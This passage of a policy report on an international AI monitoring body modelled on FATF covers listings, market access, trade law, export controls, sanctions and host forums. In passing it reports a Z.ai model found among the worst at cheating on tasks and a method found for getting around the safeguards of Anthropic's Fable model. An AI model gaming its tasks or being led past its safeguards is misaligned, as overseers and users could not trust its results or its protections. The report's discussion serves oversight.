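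RUSI's *Good Intentions* predicted in 2021 that the review would point to reforms FATF was unwilling to make. That was too pessimistic, since a new filter spares many poor countries from review. But guidance does not change a bank's calculation of whether a customer in a listed country is worth the risk of a fine. A national regulator could change it by promising not to fine a bank that had made reasonable checks on such a customer.

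The equivalent danger for AI is that a cloud company will refuse every customer in a listed state, including universities and hospitals that have never trained a frontier model. Each listing should therefore state which dealings it concerns, and member states should write the same limits into their own rules. When a party leaves the list, the body should notify the same firms directly and ask them a year later whether they have resumed business with it.

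### Who could act on an AI list

Banks are unusually well placed to enforce a list, and nobody in the AI industry is in quite the same position. The law makes banks check their customers, a regulator punishes them if they don't, and they can easily give up a small country's business.

| Who | Would they notice a listing? | Could they act on it? | What would hold them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Yes, they have compliance staff | Yes, by refusing computing power or removing models from their catalogues | Several own or have invested in frontier developers |
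| Chip sellers | Yes | Only on new orders | Frontier developers are among their best customers |
| Insurers | Yes, if they ask about it on application forms | Yes, at each renewal | The largest developers could go without cover |
| Business customers | Large ones would, most small ones would not | Often within weeks, by switching models | The listed model may be the best one |
| Public buyers | Yes, if purchasing rules mention the list | Yes, through contract terms | Foreign contracts may be worth little to the developer |

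Cloud providers could do the most damage to a listed developer, since few developers can train a frontier model without renting computers. But Google owns Google DeepMind, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft partly owns OpenAI. A bank that drops Vanuatu loses a few million dollars, while a cloud provider that dropped one of these developers would be hurting its own investment. Cloud providers might well act against a small foreign laboratory but not against a large American one, the pattern that made FATF's early lists look unfair.

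A chip seller that stopped deliveries to a listed developer would affect the developer's plans for next year more than its present models, because the seller cannot switch off chips it has already sold. Insurers could put pressure on a developer through its customers. An insurer covering a hospital against errors by its AI system might charge more if the system came from a grey-listed developer, which would give the hospital a reason to ask the developer when it expected to leave the list. This works only where customers need insurance and insurers do not exclude AI from the policy.

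Business customers are the most likely to act on a listing. Many firms use a model over the internet and can switch to a competitor's after some retesting, which is easier than finding a new bank. But they would ignore a list that only repeated public test results, just as banks seem to discount FATF's list when they have better information of their own. The AI list has to include information they can't find out for themselves, such as that a developer skipped its tests or concealed an incident.

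Public buyers are the easiest to organise, because a government can instruct its own departments. A state could start by refusing new contracts with blacklisted developers and asking greylisted ones for their action plans. A ministry that needed an exception could publish its reasons.

Member states would have to impose a duty on private firms like the one that makes banks pay attention to listings. A law could require large cloud providers, and companies that use AI in hospitals, banks or power grids, to check the list and record what they did about it. Only ignoring the list would be an offence, so a firm could legally keep a listed supplier after a documented check. This would create less pressure than bank fines do, but fewer firms would drop suppliers needlessly.

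### Making market access depend on the standard

Governments can also restrict trade with uncertified states themselves. Trager and colleagues propose conditional market access, under which a state admits AI products only if every jurisdiction in their supply chain holds a certificate from the international body. A bank in a member state could not buy fraud-detection software built on a model from an uncertified country, even if a firm in a certified country had written the software. Members could also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified states. Exporters from certified states might still need to meet other conditions.

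The export rules draw on those of the groups of states that coordinate controls on missile technology and chemical weapons ingredients. Members of these groups tell one another about sensitive sales and follow a "no undercut" policy, so that a buyer refused by one cannot simply buy from another.

Each government will be tempted to leave enforcement to others, since a ban upsets its own importers. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification. If France let in uncertified products to please a trading partner, it would risk losing its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political will, but under this condition governments would have to make an effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues point to maritime rules where such a requirement has worked.

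They acknowledge that states would find this version harder to agree on at the start, and that if a large market left, others might follow until only a voluntary scheme remained. They also cite a study of international treaties which found that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. This supports using trade measures, though states may attach them mainly to agreements they already intend to keep.

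Customs officers cannot do this job alone, because most AI arrives over the internet. Trager and colleagues compare the problem to tracking certified timber, which carries records from the forest to the shop, and mention emerging standards for tracking digital files. For AI, the seller would have to declare which models its product uses, and the regulator would check a sample of declarations. A firm that lied would be hard to catch unless an employee reported it.

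### How the FAA does it for airlines

Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether foreign countries' aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards, without grading individual airlines. If an authority falls short, Trager and colleagues note, the FAA can keep that country's airlines out of the United States.

In practice the FAA often uses a milder penalty. In May 2021 it found that Mexico's regulator did not meet the standards. Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States, so passengers with tickets could still travel, but the airlines could not add new flights just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. US airlines also had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico strengthened its aviation law and regulator, and the FAA lifted the restrictions in September 2023.

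An AI body could recommend the same freeze for grey-listed parties. Models already on sale would remain available, but members would admit no new ones until the regulator or developer had completed its action plan. A freeze would hurt an AI developer sooner than an airline, because an airline can fly the same aircraft for 20 years, while a model loses customers to newer rivals within months. It would also spare hospitals and firms the sudden loss of software they depend on. Members could reserve full exclusion, with several months' notice, for black-listed parties.

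Other governments also use ICAO's work. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum, so neither the United States nor China objects in principle to judging foreigners by an international standard. But the FAA makes its own assessments, which can differ from ICAO's. ICAO removed its red flag from Thailand in October 2017, while the FAA kept its restrictions until April 2025. Members of an AI body should agree to lift their restrictions when the body removes a party from its list. Otherwise, a listed state would not know exactly what it had to do to get them lifted.

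### What trade law allows

Trager and colleagues point to aviation and shipping as evidence that states can make entry conditional on meeting an international standard. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid import bans and discrimination between trading partners, but allow exceptions, for instance to protect human life or essential security.

The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp imports from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly, by demanding essentially its own methods and negotiating seriously with only some of the affected countries. The United States then agreed to accept other equally effective methods, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. Under the same reasoning, an AI regime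 would have a fair chance of being upheld if it specified results, let each state choose the legal means and offered talks to every state before imposing a ban.

An international standard also helps a country defend its product regulations in a trade dispute, because WTO rules presume that regulations based on one do not create unnecessary barriers to trade. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the Appellate Body ruled that a body countries could join only by invitation did not qualify as an international standardizing body. A club of founding countries would lose this advantage unless every WTO member could join on the same terms.

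Much of WTO law covers goods, but selling access to a model online is probably a service. Each state's duties on services depend on which markets it has promised to open. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. For now, retaliation by a trading partner is a greater risk to a member of an AI body than a WTO ruling.

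### When the listed state owns the market

FATF's lists and the FAA's ratings work because the enforcers control something the listed party needs. American and European banks handle much of the world's money, and airlines want to fly to the United States. In AI, the United States has the largest market, designs most of the advanced chips and is home to the biggest cloud companies. Conditional market access would therefore give the United States strong leverage over a small state, but give small states little leverage over the United States.

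PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an October reply by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to pool their markets and admit only developers that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr suggest settling the agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and note that more than 30 political leaders have already endorsed an international AI agency.

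Pooling matters because a developer will compare the cost of meeting the standard with the profit it would lose by leaving. Suppose a developer sells $20 billion a year and keeps 40 per cent of each sale after the cost of serving the customer. A country that accounts for 2 per cent of its sales is then worth $160 million a year. If testing, audits and later releases cost $500 million a year, the developer will abandon up to three such countries, which are worth $480 million together. Four are worth $640 million, so complying is cheaper. Ten are worth $1.6 billion. The developer would also need to run most of the tests only once, so it could sell in every member state for little more than the cost of entering the first.

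A single country can sometimes get a company to comply if it asks for little. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later with age checks, clearer privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Delaying a major release for months would cost a company far more than those changes. The EU is better equipped because its AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. A listing would give the Commission a good reason to open its own case, though it would not be proof under that law.

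The proposal has serious weaknesses. The economies LaForge and Orr name are together about as large as the American economy, but they do not act together, and their own firms would complain if competitors elsewhere got better models first. Washington could also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. India or South Korea might leave the pool rather than lose chips. South Korea makes memory chips and the Netherlands makes chip-making machines that American developers need, but threatening to withhold them would start a trade war that few of these governments would choose.

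The pool would have a better chance if it first asked for what American states already require, such as published safety frameworks and incident reports, and introduced audits when Illinois does. American developers would then face little extra cost, and the White House would find it harder to call the rules an attack on American industry. The pool would still have no power over models that developers used only internally or supplied only to their own governments.

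### Models that anyone can download

Control over market access gives regulators the least leverage over models with public weights, because engineers can download them without going through a seller that a regulator could keep out of the market. Engineers can also retrain a model slightly and give it a new name.

Members could still restrict the commercial use of such a model. They could forbid cloud companies to offer a listed model, require firms to declare its use in products for hospitals or banks, and exclude it from public contracts. Developers that give away weights often earn money from paid hosting or support, so a listing could also reduce their sales. These measures would not stop a criminal with a copy, and they would have little effect on a laboratory that a state pays to publish its models.

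Strict rules could push careful users towards riskier models. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that grey-listing may move payments to informal channels and cryptocurrency, though their data do not cover these. Similarly, if members froze sales of a paid American model, some customers would switch to a free one with weaker safeguards and no company watching for misuse. The monitoring body should therefore test the models customers would probably use instead before it recommends a freeze. If those are riskier, it should name the fault publicly, set a deadline and leave the product on sale with conditions, such as closer monitoring by the developer.

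## Keeping compliance lists apart from export controls and sanctions

If member states barred a listed developer's new models from their markets, its home government would probably call the listing a trade weapon. Many people would believe the charge, because the United States and China already publish lists of foreign companies and sensitive technologies, including several entries that concern AI. Governments draw up those lists to serve their own security and foreign policy, whereas a monitoring body judges conduct against a standard open to everyone. The body has to make that difference clear, or governments will treat a bad grade as a hostile act.

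### Four kinds of list

| | Compliance list | List of controlled goods | List of restricted buyers | Sanctions list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | FATF's grey and black lists | US Commerce Control List; China's catalogue of technologies | US Entity List | Lists of the US Treasury and the UN Security Council |
| Who decides | All members, by consensus | One government | A committee of US departments, by majority | Treasury officials; a committee of all 15 Council members, by consensus |
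| Ground | Failure to meet a published standard | Technical features of the item | Risk to US security or foreign policy | Treasury: conduct described in a president's order. UN: criteria in a Council resolution |
| Proof | An evaluation that the country can contest and anyone can read | None about conduct | "Reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts | Treasury: "reason to believe". UN: a case submitted by one government. Both may rely on secret evidence |
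| What becomes unlawful | Nothing, unless a government changes its own law | Exporting the item without a licence | Supplying the buyer with US-controlled items without a licence | Dealing with the party or releasing its assets |
| For whom | Nobody, until a government acts | Exporters under that government's law | American exporters, and foreign firms that resell American items | Treasury: Americans and anyone acting in the US. UN: everyone, through their own country's law |
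| How a party leaves | It completes its action plan and passes a visit | The government rewrites the entry | The committee votes unanimously | Treasury: petition or lawsuit. UN: committee decision, with an independent reviewer for one list |

FATF's lists are the only ones here that make nothing unlawful by themselves. They are also the only ones drawn up by members that must meet the same standard as the jurisdictions they list.

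The US Commerce Control List describes chips, machines and software by their technical features, without alleging wrongdoing by anyone, and gives a reason for each control, such as national security or regional stability. An exporter looks up the item and the destination to find out whether it needs a licence. A buyer in a restricted country cannot change the result, however well it behaves.

Sanctions are the most restrictive measure. When the US Treasury puts a company on its main sanctions list, Americans must freeze the company's assets and stop dealing with it, and the freeze also covers any firm in which it owns half or more. Foreign banks usually comply too, because they need access to dollars. An American hospital that used a sanctioned laboratory's model would have to stop paying for it at once, however good the model was.

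### An AI developer on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive American goods and technology without a licence. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, added Zhipu AI and nine related companies. Zhipu is a Chinese developer now known abroad as Z.ai. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the ten companies were advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. BIS reviews applications to supply them with a presumption of refusal.

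BIS gave that reason in one sentence and published no evidence for it. American law let it act without warning the companies or taking comments. The decision came from a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, which the Treasury sometimes joins. The committee needs a majority to add a name and unanimity to remove one, so a single department can block a removal, though BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets a department that disagrees take the dispute to higher committees and finally to the President. A listed company cannot use the ordinary appeals procedure. It can only ask the committee in writing to remove it, and the committee votes within 30 days.

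A listing also has little bearing on whether a company's models are safe to use. Z.ai sells its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This is allowed because the Entity List restricts what others may send to Z.ai, not what they may buy from it. Gray Swan found a Z.ai model among the worst for cheating on tasks, but that finding came almost two years after the listing and was unrelated to it.

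The US government can remove a name from the list, or keep one off it, for foreign policy reasons. In the same notice, BIS removed three Indian nuclear organisations, saying this would help energy cooperation with India. According to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), the committee approved the Chinese developer DeepSeek for listing in 2025, but the administration held back that listing and more than 100 others to avoid tension with Beijing. By June 2026, BIS had added no names since October 2025, its longest pause in more than a decade. A government is entitled to weigh its trade relations before it restricts its own exports, but if a monitoring body shelved a finding because of trade talks, nobody would have reason to trust its other findings.

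China has used its own export control list to retaliate. On 22 June its commerce ministry barred exports to ten American companies of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. According to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026), a spokesperson said this followed Washington's decision to add Chinese firms to a list of companies linked to the Chinese military.

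BIS may also list a company for what it might do. In November 2026 it added seven firms in Southeast Asia over a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. One was Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous". The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times noted in *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* that the rule described no specific violation by Apex. Listing on suspicion makes some sense for chips, because nobody can recover them once they are smuggled, but a compliance list should record only what a party has done or refused to do.

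Better conduct can help a company leave the Entity List. In November 2025 BIS removed one Chinese company and six aliases of another after they promised stronger controls on their exports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities*. But BIS had not told them in advance which steps would be enough, whereas an action plan would have.

### Where FATF's black list approaches sanctions

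FATF's call for countermeasures looks a lot like a sanctions order. In October 2025 FATF asked all countries to close North Korean bank branches on their territory, end the accounts through which North Korean banks make payments abroad, and limit business with North Koreans. It also named two measures against Iran and referred to Security Council resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. A year later it named four measures against Iran, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

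FATF's standard also depends on UN sanctions. One of its six essential Recommendations requires countries to freeze the assets of people on the UN's terrorism lists, so a country can be put on the grey list partly for failing to do so. In June 2026 FATF changed that Recommendation so that sanctions would not block humanitarian aid.

The two purposes are hardest to separate in Iran's case. Its action plan includes removing an exemption in its terrorist-financing law for groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism". Most FATF members would see the exemption as an obvious gap in a criminal law, while Tehran can present the request to remove it as a demand to change its foreign policy. Even so, FATF has published the tasks, and Iran knows that it will come off the black list once it completes them.

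An AI body should avoid asking members for broad countermeasures. If a blacklisted developer had skipped its safety tests, the body could recommend that members stop admitting the developer's untested models. Cutting off the developer's chip supply or freezing its bank accounts would punish it in ways unrelated to the skipped tests.

### A safety fault treated as an export

In the second week of June 2026, Donald Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company shut off access for every customer. Amazon had prompted the order by warning that it had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

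The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). This broadly resembles a compliance case, with a fault, a promise to fix it and an end to the restriction, but it took no more than three weeks, much faster than any FATF process.

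But there was no published standard, and the government did not say whether it had tried the same method on competitors' models. The order was also poorly suited to the fault, because under export-control law it covered only foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the same weakness. A monitoring body would have tested comparable models in the same way and published all the results.

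The order alarmed allies. The EU said it showed the need for "technological sovereignty", according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. At the G7 summit in Évian the following week, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give selected foreigners access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, a diplomat said in The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. G7 members wanted the models for the same purpose, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The scheme became less urgent once Washington lifted the controls.

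It would be safer for the United States to choose its own trusted partners, and take responsibility for the choice, than to let the monitoring body decide who counts as trusted. The United States could still use the body's published reports. Letting the body decide would give countries a strong reason to meet the standard, but it would give Washington an equally strong reason to influence the grades, since they would determine who received American technology.

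### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* reports that the bans include AI agents that serve defence and core government systems, and that the commerce ministry said the draft did not target any country. The ministry justified the draft in terms that a monitoring body might use, citing the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI "under human control", The Straits Times reported.

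A developer would need a licence to send abroad the weights or core code of a large model that met any of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage, training efficiency or safety.

Under the third test, an outstanding safety record could make a Chinese model harder to export, because the ministry wants to keep valuable technology at home and a very safe model is valuable. A compliance body would want good safety test results to make a model easier to sell abroad.

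The draft exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk notes gives developers an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. That could even add to the number of models that nobody can recall. By October, four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters, but none had reached 10^26 operations.

Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, though exporters have had to register covered transfers since the day of the announcement, according to The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026). Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted there, saw the draft as a sign that the truce with Washington was fragile and expected the United States to respond with its own restrictions. The ministry may well be worried about misuse too, but outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

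### Kadi and what a listed party is owed

Once a listing has legal force, courts will ask how the listed party could have defended itself. The leading case began in October 2001, when a Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaida. The EU froze his assets within days. He received no evidence, and the UN had nobody independent he could complain to. In 2005 he lost his first case in the EU courts, which held that they had almost no power to review a measure ordered by the Security Council.

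The EU's highest court reversed that ruling in September 2008 without judging the Council. It held that the EU regulation freezing Kadi's money had to respect fundamental rights like any other EU law, and that the EU had violated his rights to a defence, to court review and to his property. The judges gave the EU three months to correct the violations. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again.

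In July 2013 the court ruled for Kadi a second time, after examining the reasons for listing him. If a listed person disputes the reasons, the authority must substantiate them, and at least one must have a solid factual basis. Judges can look at secret evidence that the person may not see, but if the authority withholds it from the judges too, they must decide without it. Most of the allegations against Kadi had no supporting evidence, and one was too vague to answer. By then the UN committee had removed him from its list, after 11 years.

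The 2008 judgment left European governments with conflicting obligations to the Security Council and their own courts. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments and two more discussing the case with the person concerned, then reports on whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days, unless all 15 committee members agree to keep the name or one of them takes the case to the full Council. Most completed cases have ended in removal.

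The Ombudsperson cannot make governments share intelligence, and successive Ombudspersons have complained that their contracts do not protect their independence. The office now covers the lists for al-Qaida and Islamic State, but people on other UN lists, such as the one for North Korea, get no independent recommendation.

The case supports an AI body sending a developer the evidence before deciding whether to list it, as the World Bank does with firms. It also limits how far the body can use FATF's rule that the evaluated party has to prove its compliance. That rule is reasonable for grading states, because the grades do not freeze anyone's money. When a regulator may stop a company's sales because it is listed, the body should bear the burden of proof. A developer that will not answer can still be listed for failing to report, which is easy to prove. The body should never list a developer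 on evidence it could not show the developer, even if a government vouches for that evidence.

### Rules that keep the lists apart

The criteria should exclude a developer's nationality, owners, military customers and suppliers. Assessors would then ignore whether a company was on the Entity List. Z.ai could earn a clean record for testing its models and reporting incidents while BIS continued to refuse it American chips.

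Staff should also be separate. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Governments had lent the commission many of its inspectors. The Security Council replaced it that December with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. An AI body will probably have to borrow some experts, but it should pay them itself and take none from intelligence or export-control agencies. That is awkward for the United States, because its government centre for testing AI is in the same department as BIS.

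Keeping the evidence separate will cause more argument. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Suppose a laboratory has 25,000 chips, 10,000 of them smuggled. If it expects inspectors to tell Washington, it will declare only the other 15,000. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 2.3 million chip-days, so the inspectors would expect it to take five months when the laboratory could finish in three.

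The body should therefore promise not to pass what it learns to export-control or sanctions agencies. American officials would object that this protects smugglers, and they would be partly right. But without the promise, a laboratory that feared exposure would hide its smuggled chips, so the body would lose an accurate count and the officials would still learn nothing.

Export controls could also stop inspectors from working. Under the June order, Anthropic would have broken the law by letting a Kenyan or Norwegian assessor use Mythos, even in its own offices. China's draft might require a licence before foreign inspectors could take a copy of a model's weights out of the country, though tests at the laboratory should be easier to arrange. Each member should give the body's inspectors a standing exemption from its export controls when it joins.

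Finally, a listing should have no automatic legal effect. The European Commission's list of high-risk countries shows why. It mostly follows FATF's, and EU banks must make extra checks on dealings with the countries on it, although FATF asks for no such checks on grey-listed countries. FATF took the United Arab Emirates off the grey list in February 2024. The European Parliament then rejected the Commission's proposal to remove the country from the EU's list, where it stayed until the summer of 2025.

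Conditional market access would come closest to breaking this rule, because a careful developer could lose its markets over its government's failings, without any finding against the developer itself. In Europe, the developer would have good grounds to demand a hearing.

### The price of having no legal force

A list that obliges nobody to act is easy to ignore, and AI does not yet have an equivalent of the laws that make banks follow FATF's lists. A cloud company that dropped a listed developer without a legal duty to do so might also face a claim for breach of contract. Large buyers could reduce that risk by including in new contracts a right to leave if the supplier is blacklisted.

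Legally binding measures are not always obeyed either. The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea bind every UN member, and FATF has also called for countermeasures. Yet FATF reported in October 2025 that North Korea had become more connected to the international financial system. It added that reliable information had been harder to get since the UN's panel of experts on those sanctions ended, after Russia vetoed its renewal.

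Members of an AI body could regain some pressure on black-listed developers by promising to consider every black-listing under their own law within 60 days. The national regulator would hear the developer, weigh the evidence independently and publish its decision, with reasons if it took no action. Some governments would find weak excuses to protect a useful supplier. But any lawsuit would challenge the national regulator's decision, so a developer that won in one country would not overturn the listing elsewhere.

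## Choosing the host forum

A monitoring body needs an organisation to employ its staff, hold its money and give its inspectors legal status. The founders could ask an existing organisation to do this, as FATF's founders did, or create a new one. The choice affects which governments will join.

### What a host must supply

The host must be acceptable to the governments that are meant to join the body. It also needs a legal text that allows the body to sign contracts and, if the body will inspect laboratories, gives its inspectors the right to enter them. It needs steady funding too, with enough freedom over pay to hire specialists.

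Inspectors need immunity from lawsuits and arrest over their official work. Without it, an inspector who reported that a developer had hidden an incident could face a libel suit in the developer's home courts. Inspectors also need prompt visas. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a state has one month to issue an inspector a visa valid for at least a year. But the rules also let a state reject individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran used this power to bar about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there.

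Immunity also protects secrets, because courts normally cannot order an international organisation to hand over its files. If a private inspector did the work, a company suing a frontier developer could demand the inspector's notes as evidence. The host country must also protect the organisation from spies. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

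The host should be somewhat independent of the parties that the body judges. A government that houses the body, pays much of its budget and has a frontier developer to protect has too many ways to influence the body.

### How FATF manages without a treaty

*Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, a legal commentary, traces FATF to one very short paragraph of the declaration that G7 leaders issued in Paris in July 1989. For 30 years FATF was officially temporary, with mandates of five to eight years. In April 2019 its ministers made the mandate open-ended from 2020.

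The ministers stated that FATF's mandate "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Governments could therefore join without parliamentary ratification, which made it easier for the United States and China to belong. However, FATF has no legal claim on a member that stops cooperating.

The OECD provides FATF's secretariat and houses it at its Paris headquarters, and FATF's members pay for it. Because the staff work for the OECD, they have the same immunities as other OECD officials. But according to FATF, they take instructions from its president. OECD members have no vote on FATF's lists unless they also belong to FATF.

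FATF, which the OECD hosts, is cheap to run. FATF (2025) reported 68 staff in mid-2024, eight of them on loan from governments, and a budget of €14.3 million. A year later it had 86 staff from 27 countries, according to *GAFI Reporte anual 2024-2025* (Gómez Muñoz, 2026), and the budget items for 2025 add up to €15.4 million. Staff cost €11.4 million of that, and the OECD's fixed charge was just under €1 million, or about 6 per cent. The budget leaves out the assessors, whose own governments pay them.

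About a third of the money (34 per cent in the earlier report) came from voluntary contributions to particular projects. Ministers agreed in April 2024 to increase core funding. An AI body should start with more core funding, because a member can withdraw a voluntary contribution during an awkward evaluation.

A similar arrangement would let an AI body review regulators, since the assessors come by invitation and mostly hold meetings. It would be too weak for inspecting laboratories, because an assessor on loan from a government has no right to see a model and has no immunity in the country under review unless that country grants it.

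### The candidates

| Host | The two AI powers | Legal basis | Money and staff | Immunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency | Both are UN members, but Washington is opposed | A treaty, or an Assembly resolution with no power to inspect | Members' dues, often late | Yes |
| OECD | United States only, though China could join the new body | Ministers' mandate | Available at once | Yes, for staff |
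| G7 | United States only | Political declaration | None | None |
| G20 | Both | Political declaration | None | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | United States only | Informal agreement | Skilled national testers, no staff of its own | None |
| Council of Europe | United States has signed the AI convention, China has not | Treaty | Experienced secretariat | Yes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China only | Founding agreement signed in July 2026 | Still being set up | To be settled with China |
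| New free-standing body | Whoever joins | Ministers' mandate and a host country's law | Built from nothing | By agreement with the host country |
| Private or mixed body | Companies from both could take part | Company or foundation law | Industry fees | Usually none |

No candidate has everything, and the ones that could start soonest have the least authority to inspect anyone.

### The United Nations

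The UN General Assembly has already created two AI institutions: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments talk. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and its second session will be in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). About 170 countries took part in Geneva. Guterres said that 111 of them had never before joined a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. No other forum includes nearly as many countries, and a monitoring body needs that reach if every state is to report incidents.

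Neither the panel nor the Dialogue monitors anyone. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and her co-author Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, point out that the panel and the diplomats have no formal channel between them. The two led the Dialogue's work on safety, and they want the panel's evidence to enter the negotiations before May. They also want a common baseline built from existing codes and a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to attend.

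The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework with annexes, including a common method for evaluating frontier models. Guterres's proposal in Bridgetown is looser. His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the risk framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Berliner Zeitung found no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, and the closing declaration named no donors for a proposed $3 billion fund to help countries build AI capacity.

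A UN monitoring body could take two forms. The General Assembly can create a subsidiary organ by vote, with no veto and no ratification, but it cannot oblige a state to admit inspectors. The other is an agency with its own treaty and a formal link to the UN, like the IAEA. Setting up such an agency takes time even when the great powers want it. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute came into force in July 1957.

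Supporters of the UN want every state to have a say. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying in July, "Every nation needs a seat at the table". Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no part in making rules that affect them. Her point is strong, because a customer in Bridgetown can lose money to an AI agent built in San Francisco, but it supports including small states in writing the standard more than giving them a vote on each listing.

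Even the Call's sponsors are flexible about the UN. Stubb said he personally preferred something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep options open so that nobody rejected the body just because of the UN label, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which drew on a Politico interview. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the matter, since both groups are more focused than the UN.

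### The OECD

The OECD could house an AI body within months. It employs AI policy staff, runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, and has housed FATF for decades. A body it hosts can also have a different membership from its own. For example, the Global Forum on Transparency, which grades how well tax authorities share information, has more than 160 members on an equal footing, including China, while the OECD has 38.

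The OECD works by consensus, so the United States could stop it from hosting a body that Washington disliked. Many developing countries would also see the OECD as a rich countries' club, and rich countries do run it. The United States is also the largest contributor to the OECD's core budget, which matters if the body grades US companies such as OpenAI and Google.

The OECD looks like a good host if the United States is willing and China does not object to a body based there. China might accept this, since it belongs to FATF, whose secretariat is housed at the OECD. But FATF's assessors do not visit Chinese AI laboratories, and China may be stricter about which organization employs inspectors who would.

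### The G7, the G20 and the companies' coalition

The G7 and G20 are meetings with no staff, money or legal personality, so they can found a body but cannot house it. G7 governments started FATF and helped turn a forum of financial regulators into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 launched in 2009 to watch for risks to the world's financial system.

Shankar argues in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* that the G7's AI work could spread as FATF did, starting with a few like-minded governments and adding regional bodies. He accepts that FATF's lists do not transfer easily to AI. Limiting a country's access to advanced models or cloud services would first require much more agreement within the G7 on AI policy and data protection.

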